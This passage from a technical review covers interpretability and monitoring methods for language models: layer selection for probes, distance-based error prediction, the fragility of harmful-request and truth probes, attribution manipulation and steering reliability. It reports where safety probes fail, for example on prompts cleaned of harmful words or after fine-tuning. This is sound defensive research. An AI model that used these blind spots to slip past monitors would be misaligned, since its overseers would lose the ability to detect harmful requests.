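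The same experiments show how choosing a layer differs from flagging an answer. Wang and colleagues also tested the LID score that Yin and colleagues had proposed for individual answers. Without truncation, its average AUROC was only 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.56 for Mistral. The models had written these answers themselves, and Yin and colleagues had used three of the same datasets, so the human-written answers in TruthfulQA cannot be the only reason for the weak results in the earlier re-test.

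### Label-free selection on other tasks

Batra and colleagues tested criteria for choosing a layer without labels, on tasks such as classifying news by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their main comparison covers 383 combinations of dataset, settings and encoder (a type of model that reads the whole text at once). The best layer scored 3.0 percentage points above the last layer on average. Choosing the layer with the highest TwoNN dimension scored 0.9 points below the last layer, and choosing by RankMe scored 0.45 points above it.

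Batra and colleagues' own index did better, with a gain of 1.2 points. It combines the spread of the vectors over directions, the shape of that spread, a stability term and a preference for layers about four fifths of the way through the network. The stability term favours layers with a high TwoNN dimension and a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Removing the whole term reduced the gain to 0.94 points, but that test does not separate the dimension's contribution from the ratio's. On models that process text from left to right, as most chat models do, the index gained only 0.11 of a possible 1.6 points, although these models were tested only on multiple-choice questions.

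They did not test the first-peak rule, but their results show that a criterion can work on one kind of task and fail on another. RankMe was among the better single measurements they compared, yet it did poorly at finding layers for detecting false answers.

### Dimension during fine-tuning

*Less is More* follows a model through training by averaging local TwoNN estimates of dimension over sampled tokens, usually in the last layer. Fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on dialogues clearly lowered this mean on held-out dialogues but hardly changed it on Wikipedia or Reddit text. The change therefore reflects how the model has adapted to particular data.

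One experiment concerned grokking, in which a network generalises suddenly, long after it has learned its training examples. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. All the models soon fitted their training data almost perfectly. Those trained on 10% or 15% of the sums did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and their mean dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. In the models that generalised, the mean dimension rose and then fell sharply. The researchers calculated it from training examples alone, but it fell as validation accuracy rose, so it gave little advance warning.

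In a model that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue, validation loss reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches, but accuracy was still improving, so stopping there would have been too early. The mean dimension kept falling until about 25,000 batches, roughly when accuracy levelled off. A developer with labelled validation data could have seen this from the accuracy itself, so the dimension is most useful when no such data exist.

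The third case was an emotion classifier that overfitted. Its mean dimension fell from about 9.9 to 7.25 after one epoch, then rose to about 8 over later epochs. Validation loss rose sharply after the first epoch, but a measure that gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones kept improving until about the third. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest dimension would have avoided most of the overfitting but lost accuracy on rare emotions.

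These experiments used small models and four to six training runs per setting. The researchers also warn that the values are not comparable between architectures. A developer can follow changes only within one training run, and can recognise a minimum only after the dimension has started to rise again. The estimates take about 20 minutes for a typical dataset on a two-core machine, which is longer than those for the first-peak rule take.

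### Last-layer dimension and task accuracy

If low dimension accompanies good generalisation, it might also identify the better of two models. Ansuini and colleagues found a strong relationship of this kind in image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is much weaker. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* covers 28 models answering multiple-choice questions and estimates the dimension of what each model's last feed-forward block adds to the final token's vector.

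Among six Llama models, lower dimension went with higher accuracy on all nine datasets, but the correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.72. With six models, these correlations would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none were. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also had a large influence on the results, because it had both the lowest dimension and the highest accuracy on at least eight of the datasets.

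The researchers then included every model that did better than guessing and concluded that the correlation disappeared. It did disappear on six datasets, where it ranged from −0.28 to 0.25, but it remained between −0.66 and −0.81 on two film-review datasets and one on cause and effect. On social science questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% with a dimension of 13.6, while Mistral-7B scored 68% with a dimension of 22.9. A developer could not have told from dimension that these two models were almost equally accurate.

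### Why both high and low dimension can be favourable

The studies seem to disagree about whether high dimension is good, but they measure different things:

| | First-peak rule | *Less is More* | *Geometry of Decision Making* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Layers of one model | Checkpoints of one model | Different models |
| Layer | Usually a middle one | Usually the last | The last |
| Vectors | One per answer | Tokens sampled from whole texts | One per question |
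| Target | Accuracy of a separate probe | Model's performance on its training task | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
| Favourable dimension | An early peak | Falling | Low, but only on some datasets |

The target probably explains most of the difference. A classifier for seven emotions needs only the information that distinguishes them, so training can improve it by removing other variation. A middle layer of a general-purpose model has to carry information for many possible answers, and a probe can use any of it. High dimension there may show that the model has combined a lot of information, but it doesn't show that the information includes whether an answer is true.

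The layer alone doesn't explain the difference, because *Less is More* also found that fine-tuning lowered the dimension in earlier layers. The choice of vectors matters too. Sampled tokens and last tokens have different kinds of neighbours, so one estimate could rise while the other falls, even in the same layer of the same model.

### Choosing a layer with few labels

With a small validation set, the scores from an exhaustive search are noisy. If a developer has 100 labelled answers, half of them false, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. If all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.85 by chance. The real inflation is smaller because every layer is scored on the same answers, but *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) gives it as a reason not to choose the peak of a noisy layer curve. The inflation mainly affects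 the reported score, since choosing among equally good layers does no harm. The developer should measure the final probe on answers that weren't used to choose the layer.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by using each example for both training and testing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation on the training data to compare all 32 layers. The probe's direction was the difference between the two class means, which takes almost no time to compute. The researchers then chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC and tested the probes on separate datasets.

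The first-peak rule uses no labels, so the developer can keep all of them for training and testing the probe, but it needs plenty of unlabelled text. If TwoNN's assumptions hold, its random error is about 1% with the 10,000 answers Wang and colleagues used. With 100 answers, the error would be about 10%, which could create false peaks. Wang and colleagues had 1,000 labelled validation answers in most of their tests, so they did not show whether the rule has a larger advantage when labels are scarce. They tested it on false answers and unfaithful summaries, but not on harmful requests.

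The company in the running example would do better to start with a cross-validated search of every layer, because this measures how well the probe detects harm. If several layers score about equally well, the company could use the first peak to choose among them.

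## Predicting which probe and classifier outputs are wrong

Distance from the training data can reveal only some of a classifier's mistakes, and in direct tests it usually predicts errors less well than the classifier's own confidence does. Its predictions improve when the developer also measures the distance to past mistakes. Most of these tests use image classifiers, and there is little evidence about the individual errors of language-model probes.

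### Three sources of error

A probe can be wrong because a request lies near its decision boundary or far from the training data. It can also be wrong on a request surrounded by training data, if the probe learned a cue that usually accompanies harm instead of harm itself.

Suppose representations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Safe training requests centre on (−2, 0) and unsafe ones on (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best probe ignores x₂ and estimates the probability of harm as 1/(1 + exp(−4x₁)). The table shows four harmless requests, and the probe classifies only the last one correctly.

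| Request | Position | Estimated probability of harm | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question about medication | (0.1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| Pasted server log | (2, 9) | above 0.999 | 9.0 |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | (2, 0) | above 0.999 | 0 |
| Bean recipe in Swahili | (−2, 9) | below 0.001 | 9.0 |

Low confidence flags the medication question, because its probability is close to one half. Its distance is not unusual enough to flag it, since about 16% of ordinary training requests lie at least 1.9 from their own class mean. If the two classes were much further apart, the boundary would run through an empty gap and distance would also flag the question, but low confidence would already be enough to flag it.

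Flagging inputs by distance catches the server log, which the probe misclassified with near-total confidence. A geometric flag is most useful for confident errors like this one. However, the bean recipe, which the probe classified correctly, is equally far away, so the flag raises one false alarm for each error it finds here.

Neither score picks out the Python question. A distance could help only if some other coordinate separated the question from harmful requests, and the representation may not contain that difference, as in the earlier example of the dog and the trucks. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is why many of their unfamiliar conversations looked like familiar ones.

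### Probes that learned the wrong cue

Mistakes like the one on the Python question are common in probes for harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained such probes on the last-token vectors of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so a probe could do well on these datasets without representing harm.

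To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on harmful prompts from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
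|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the cleaned prompts as harmful, so they had learned the way people phrase harmful instructions. They had also learned trigger words, and they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary.

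The recovery on paraphrased prompts is harder to interpret, because these probes tended to classify unfamiliar prompts as harmless. Probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts and tested on two others detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts. The paraphrases may therefore have been classified as harmless partly because they differed from the training data. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would help to show how much of the recovery this explains.

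The two failures look different in plots of the leading principal components. The cleaned prompts lay among the harmful ones, while prompts from unseen datasets formed separate clusters. A distance score would therefore probably flag the unseen datasets and accept the cleaned prompts. However, the researchers did not compute one, and such plots can hide differences along other directions.

Asking the language model whether a prompt is harmful may work better for wrong-cue errors. Three models answered this question correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Those datasets contained original prompts, not cleaned ones, so the results do not show that the models would have avoided the probes' mistakes.

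### Truth probes on reworded statements

Unfamiliar wording also makes truth harder to read from a model's activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or reordering them to sound like Yoda. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered dataset was, then fitted a line relating it to the AUROC of a truth probe. The study covers ten models, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes.

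For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple true-or-false statements, the slope was −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a small neural network and −0.64 for P(True), which uses the model's own answer about whether the statement is true. All three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The neural network's slope was −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Across models, the slope on the true-or-false statements ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B.

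These results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised, but if they had standardised both variables within each fit, each slope would equal the correlation and could not fall below −1. They report a slope of −1.76, and also one of −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset. Comparing the steepness of decline across datasets or models is therefore risky.

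The experiment also differs from deployment because Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset and tested it on statements altered in the same way. They wanted to know whether the model still separated true from false. The test statements were therefore not far from the probe's training data. Accuracy fell because true and false statements became harder to separate, which would tend to bring them closer to the probe's boundary. A probe trained only on the original statements could do even worse on the altered ones, but they did not measure how much worse.

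The study also did not measure local geometry, and Domenichelli and colleagues found that perplexity correlates only moderately with it. Perplexity also did not fully predict how much the AUROC fell. Translation hardly changed perplexity, but relative to that change it lowered the AUROC more than the other alterations did. The AUROC held up better on some topics with high perplexity, such as electrical engineering, than on others with low perplexity, such as American history. Each point in these fits was a whole dataset, so the slopes do not show whether perplexity can identify the individual statements that a probe gets wrong.

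### Measuring distance to past mistakes

Most tests of whether distance to training points predicts individual errors have used image classifiers. Heinrich Jiang and colleagues introduced an early method, the Trust Score, in 2018. It discards training points in sparse regions, then divides the input's distance to the nearest remaining point of any other class by its distance to the nearest remaining point of the predicted class. When the ratio is near 1, the input is about as close to another class as to the predicted one, so the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

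When the Trust Score is computed with class means instead of nearest points, the medication question, the server log and the bean recipe all have a ratio of about 1.1. The Python question has an infinite ratio, so it appears completely trustworthy. The Trust Score can therefore catch errors near the boundary and errors far from the data with one number, but not errors from a wrong cue. Heng and Soh note in *Know When to Abstain* (2025) that the score proved ineffective on high-dimensional images.

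In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues used the k-th-neighbour distance in the representations of deep networks to detect images from new sources. Other researchers then adopted this distance as an error score, assuming that images far from the training data are more likely to be misclassified.

Heng and Soh replace that assumption with a comparison between the classifier's past successes and mistakes. Let p_c(x) be the density at x of inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting outputs only when the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) exceeds a threshold lets through the fewest errors for any given share of correct outputs rejected.

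The densities can be estimated from neighbours. If u is the distance from x to its k-th nearest correctly classified example and v the distance to its k-th nearest misclassified one, the density formula for nearest neighbours gives

p_c(x)/p_w(x) ≈ (N_w/N_c)·(v/u)ᵈ,

where N_c and N_w are the numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and d is the dimension. Ranking inputs by v/u is then the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, provided, as with the plain neighbour distance, that d is the same everywhere. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms of the distances to the k nearest examples in each group, which worked slightly better than using only the k-th.

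This score can detect some wrong-cue errors. If the company's records contain many false alarms on programming questions, a new question about killing a process will lie close to them, so the score will flag it. The score would also flag a harmful request at the same position, which is reasonable if the probe is often wrong there.

Heng and Soh tested the method on two large image classifiers, using ImageNet and several altered versions of it, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. They also tested a smaller language model that classified Amazon reviews. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted outputs over all levels of coverage. Lower values are better. The logit gap is the difference between the classifier's two highest raw class scores.

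| Score | CLIP, average of 7 image tests | EVA, average of 4 image tests | Reviews, familiar source | Reviews, including a shifted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 8.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Logit gap | 5.7% | 4.1% | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| Plain neighbour distance | 9.8% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 21.3% |
| Neighbour distance, right against wrong | 5.9% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Right against wrong, plus logit gap | 5.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 13.8% |

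Plain neighbour distance did worse than the top probability in every column, even though most of the image tests included unfamiliar kinds of picture. A score that compares right with wrong examples made up most of the difference, but on images it was still slightly worse than the logit gap. Combining that score with the logit gap lowered the average error rate by about 12% for CLIP and 3% for EVA, relative to the logit gap alone. For reviews, the best combination used Mahalanobis distances and the top probability. It reached 11.9% on the familiar source, barely better than the top probability alone.

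The gain also shrinks with fewer labelled examples. For CLIP on ordinary ImageNet, the logit gap scored 4.83%. The combined score was 3.98% with the full set of labelled training images, 4.58% with 1% of them and 4.81% with 0.1%, or about one image per class.

A company with a small probe would also have trouble finding enough mistakes. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 450 training prompts perfectly, which leaves no wrong examples to measure distances to. On 1,000 held-out requests, a probe with a 5% error rate would make about 50 mistakes. Heng and Soh found that 25 to 50 neighbours worked best, so each neighbourhood would contain at least half of the known errors and would hardly be local.

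### When adding distance makes confidence worse

Combining distance with confidence can even make error prediction worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared five error scores on the 10,000 test images, 708 of which the network misclassified. The distance score standardised each coordinate and measured how far an image lay from the mean of its predicted class. Gogulapati computed these means from 931 correctly classified images not used in training.

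| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.923 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Top probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

The distance score clearly did better than accepting images at random, which would leave about 354 errors among 5,000 images. But adding it to the two confidence scores lowered the AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. It did the most harm among the images that the classifier was most confident about. Confidence alone left only eight errors in the most trusted half, so adding distance could help catch very few errors there but could misrank many correct outputs.

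The three-part score was a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 images with 76 errors. A better fit could have given distance a weight of zero and done no worse than confidence, so the drop reflects how the scores were combined as well as the distance score itself. Gogulapati suggests that most top probabilities are so close to 1 that even a modest distance term changes their ranking, but did not test this.

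Distance also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati chose thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted images would be at most 5%. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the threshold, the system could accept 84.8% of test images using entropy, 80.6% using the three-part score and 62.0% using distance alone. With 250 labelled images, it could accept 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold on the other two scores met the requirement.

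Gogulapati's test covers one training run on one dataset, with a simple distance and no images from unfamiliar sources, so it omits the conditions in which distance should help most. Heng and Soh's results suggest that adding unfamiliar images would not be enough to make a plain distance score work well. Their method improved by also using the positions of misclassified examples, which Gogulapati's distance leaves out.

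### A representation trained to hide the difference

Distance may not reveal that new inputs differ systematically from the training data. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) studied skin lesion classifiers, comparing 5,067 images from ISIC, the collection that supplied the training images, with 2,298 from another collection, PAD-UFES. The test used 13 saved models in three groups that differed in one training setting. Each model represented a lesion with 16 numbers.

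Seven of eight scores had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.42 for identifying PAD-UFES images. They included Mahalanobis distance, cosine distance, neighbour distances with three values of k, and kernel density. The eighth, a confidence score called energy, averaged 0.45. Yet supervised probes trained on the same 16 numbers to tell the collections apart had average AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81 in each group.

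The AUROCs were below 0.5 because PAD-UFES images usually lay closer to the class means than ISIC images did. Their median squared Mahalanobis distance was between 8 and 9, compared with 13 to 14 for ISIC. Reversing the distance scores would raise their AUROCs to about 0.6, still well below those of the probes. An operator would also need examples from the new source to know that the scores should be reversed.

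This is an unusually hard test for distance because the training procedure was designed to make the two collections indistinguishable. It used PAD-UFES images without their diagnoses, so these images were not new to the models. For one conventional ResNet-50, the distance scores averaged 0.83 and the probes at least 0.98. That model also had a different architecture and represented each image with 2,048 numbers, so the comparison does not show how much of the failure was due to the training procedure.

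Overall anisotropy was not a useful warning either. Across the three groups, the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance rose from about 75 to 5,300, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance stayed near 0.40.

Tran measured whether the scores distinguished images by source, not whether the classifier misdiagnosed them. The study shows that a supervised probe can find a difference that distance does not detect, but the probe needs labelled examples from both sources.

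### Evidence on language-model probes

Few published studies test whether distance can predict which of a language-model probe's outputs are wrong. Most related studies predict how well a probe will work overall on a new dataset, or how much training data it will need.

One way to predict transfer is to compare probe directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on different tasks mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, and that they transferred successfully only when their directions aligned. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds a much stronger relationship by taking the variance of the test data into account. For probe directions w_A and w_B and test covariance Σ, it uses

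w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)·(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same strong relationship in eight combinations of model, layer and concept.

The similarity formula computes the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe works well in the test domain, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first's should work well there too. But training a reference probe in the new domain requires labels, and a developer who has them can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The similarity helps explain why a probe transfers, but it has only one value per probe and dataset, so it cannot identify individual requests on which the probe is likely to be wrong.

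Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested 118 possible predictors of how much training data a probe needs, including measures of how well the classes separate. The study trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions, using conversations written by other language models. For each of 14 evaluation datasets, it measured how many training conversations gave half of the achievable improvement. None of the predictors met the study's criteria for predicting that number, but with only 14 datasets, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

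For all three concepts, the average directions for different kinds of conversation were nearly perpendicular. But probes trained on one kind of artificial high-stakes conversation still had a median AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following probes, so perpendicular directions alone are not enough to predict failure. Training probes on one kind of conversation and testing them on the others gave Checkervarty a better indication of which concepts needed more data.

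A probe can also become less reliable when the model it reads changes. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning often leaves the monitored information in the activations but moves it away from the direction that the old probe reads. The paper reports that developers can use features measured before deployment to predict which monitors will degrade.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes closer to predicting errors caused by a wrong cue, although it studies the language model's own reasoning. It trains a supervised probe on the model's internal activations to predict which families of physics problems make the model sensitive to a misleading shortcut. On 135 families, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a fitted score based on the model's output entropy, which takes little compute. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074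 to 0.141, so the probe did not clearly improve on the entropy score. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive families and the entropy score missed 64%.

The company in the running example could run the missing test. It would keep its probe fixed, collect new requests with reliable labels, and exclude those near the decision threshold, which it can already identify by their low confidence. It would then measure how well distance ranks errors above correct outputs among the rest, separately for familiar and unfamiliar sources. With 100 confident errors among about 9,000 outputs, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish it from chance. If confident errors are 1% of the traffic, the company would need to label about 10,000 requests to find 100.

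## Predicting when attributions and steering work

Geometry predicts fairly well which behaviours a developer can change with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations. The useful predictors measure how consistent and well separated the training examples are, while intrinsic dimension predicts little. For attributions, theory links failures to the curvature of the model's output and the shape of the data, but no study seems to have tested whether local intrinsic dimension or density predicts which attributions can be trusted.

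### What counts as a good attribution

A good attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does with this input, and stable, meaning that it changes little when the input changes slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a standard measure of unfaithfulness, called infidelity:

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ holds the attribution's scores, f is the model's output and I is a random change subtracted from the input x. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the change in output from the scores.

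How accurate an attribution appears depends on which changes the test makes. Suppose a request contains both "kill" and "murder", and a probe's score is 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Attribution A gives each word 0, and attribution B gives each word 0.5. Deleting one word leaves the score at 1, which A predicts exactly, while B has a squared error of 0.25. Deleting both words lowers the score by 1, which B predicts exactly, while A has a squared error of 1.

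Two other common measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the output stays about the same when only the highest-scoring words are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the output drops when those words are deleted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations differently. A geometric score might therefore predict faithfulness by one measure and not by another.

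*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Without the second condition, a test that deletes words may only measure how the model reacts to broken sentences.

Max-sensitivity measures stability as the most an attribution can change when the input moves by up to a given distance. Stability isn't enough by itself, since an attribution that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable but useless.

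### Curvature and unstable explanations

Many attributions for images use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that someone can replace such an explanation almost at will without changing the model's output. They took two random images from ImageNet and used the explanation of one as a target. They then adjusted the other image to minimise

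‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the adjusted image, h(x′) its explanation, h* the target explanation and g the network's output. The weight γ controls how strongly the method keeps the output constant.

They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on a VGG-16 classifier. The new explanations closely resembled the targets, although the changes to the images were hardly visible. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were similar for three other networks.

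All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction by a large angle while the output stays constant. For example, if a model's output is the distance from the origin in two dimensions, inputs with equal output form circles. A step of 0.1 along the circle turns the gradient by 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

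Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for networks with smooth activation functions. If h is the gradient rescaled to length one, then for two inputs p and q on the same surface,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q),

where λ_max is the largest curvature nearby and d(p, q) is the distance along the surface. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, so their surfaces consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation limits the curvature. In their experiments, this largely restored the original explanations. It needs only one pass forward and back through the network, whereas SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, typically needs 10 to 50.

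*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs often makes it both more stable and more faithful, and proves that under certain conditions averaging does not worsen infidelity. Smoothing might have been expected to reduce faithfulness, because a smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

For the linear probe in the running example, the surfaces of equal score are flat in representation space. The gradient with respect to the representation is w for every request, so curvature can't make the gradient unstable. But an attribution to words also passes through the language model's layers below the probe, which are curved.

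The theorem gives an upper limit on how much an explanation can change, and the experiments used deliberately altered images. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test whether curvature predicts which attributions are wrong on ordinary inputs. Curvature is also a property of the model's function, whereas LID and density describe where the data lie, so two classifiers could have very different curvature around the same images.

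### Gradients along the data surface

A model's behaviour on its data doesn't determine how it responds to changes that never occur in the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses this freedom to manipulate explanations. For example, if all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ give the same output for every data point. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10), so a gradient attribution for the second function would assign most of the importance to a coordinate that never varies.

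Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that gradient-based attributions are more meaningful the more they lie along the data surface. At each image x, the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look natural form the tangent space. They project the attribution E onto this space and compute

‖proj E‖ / ‖E‖,

which is 1 if the attribution lies entirely along the surface and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For the second function above, the value is 0.1.

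Even a random attribution scores about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the surface and d is the number of input coordinates. A higher local dimension therefore raises the score even when the attribution is no better, so comparisons between images from regions of different dimension have to account for this.

Finding the tangent space of real images is hard, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. For handwritten digits, they used an autoencoder to generate new images from 10 numbers each, which gave the exact tangent space. For photographs and medical scans, they used rebuilt versions of the originals.

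On the digits, with 1,024 pixels, a random attribution would score 0.1. The raw gradient scored 0.31, and multiplying it by the input raised the score to 0.40. These scores are ratios of lengths, so 0.31 means only about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies along the surface. The raw gradient scored above chance but lowest of the four attribution methods on all six datasets.

People also preferred attributions that lay more along the surface. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10 photographs, participants chose the gradient multiplied by the input as better highlighting the object 217 times, and the raw gradient 36 times. In 600 comparisons of two random attributions for the same digit, they picked the more aligned one as more structured 315 times and the less aligned one 143 times. However, participants were judging how sensible the attributions looked, and an attribution can look sensible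 but still misdescribe the model.

Bordt and colleagues also used a test that removes the pixels rated most important, retrains the classifier and measures how much accuracy it loses. On the digits, the gradient multiplied by the input did best of the four methods, but a ranking of pixels based only on the tangent space, with no information about the classifier, did better. So a ranking can do well on this test by finding where the digits vary, even if a particular classifier does not use those pixels.

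They conclude that lying along the surface is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because a random direction within the tangent space would get a perfect score. Whether it is necessary depends on what the explanation is for. In the example with two coordinates, the gradient (1, 10) correctly predicts the effect of changing x₂. It misleads only a user who wants to know how the model treats realistic inputs.

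Accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate while nearly half of its gradients lie along the surface and nearly half are perpendicular to it. In their experiments on digits, alignment rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, raised the gradient's score from 0.31 to 0.68.

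*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found, however, that adversarial training makes explanations sparser and more stable when the input changes, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the output. This is close to the weakness that Dombrowski and colleagues exploited, in which explanations change while outputs do not. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps restored stability relative to the output without making the explanations less sparse.

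### The missing test of LID and density

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have correlated LID, neighbourhood density or Mahalanobis distance with the faithfulness of individual attributions. The closest work on anisotropy is *SaliencyDecor* (2026), which traces unstable image attributions partly to correlations between learned features, one source of anisotropy. Training the network to reduce these correlations consistently improved attribution quality on image benchmarks. However, the method changes the whole network, so the results do not show that an anisotropic network's worst attributions can be identified individually.

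The company in the running example could run such a test without human labels. For each request, it would delete random sets of words, measure the attribution's infidelity and check whether infidelity is higher for requests with high LID or low density. It would have to divide the squared errors by the variance of the score changes, because otherwise attributions would look unfaithful for requests whose scores simply change a lot. It would also have to compare requests of similar length, since length affects both the LID estimate and the effect of deleting a word.

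### Agreement and separation in steering

Steering is easier to check than attribution because the developer can see whether the behaviour changed. The most common recipe uses pairs of examples, such as a question followed by an honest answer and the same question followed by a dishonest one. The steering vector s is the average difference between the two representations at some layer:

s = (1/n)·Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

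The developer then adds λs to the activations at that layer while the model runs, where λ sets the strength.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour. They trained each vector on 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions, measuring how much steering changed the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. Steering worked on average, but it shifted this difference the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

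Two measurements on the training pairs predicted which datasets would do well. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Separation is the distance between the two groups along the steering direction, divided by their typical standard deviation:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √[(v⁺ + v⁻)/2],

where m and v are the mean and variance of each group's positions along that direction. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way.

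Part of the link between agreement and effect size is arithmetic. If every pair's difference has length L, the steering vector's length is L times the agreement. With λ fixed at 1, a dataset with an agreement of 0.6 therefore gets a push twice as long as one with 0.3. The share of questions pushed the wrong way is better evidence, because a longer push should change the size of the effect more than its direction.

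Raising agreement does not necessarily improve steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that adding instructions or worked examples made the pairs agree more. The resulting vectors steered no better overall, even though vectors from different prompt types pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86). Agreement can therefore help compare behaviours when the prompt format is fixed, but it is not a good basis for choosing the format.

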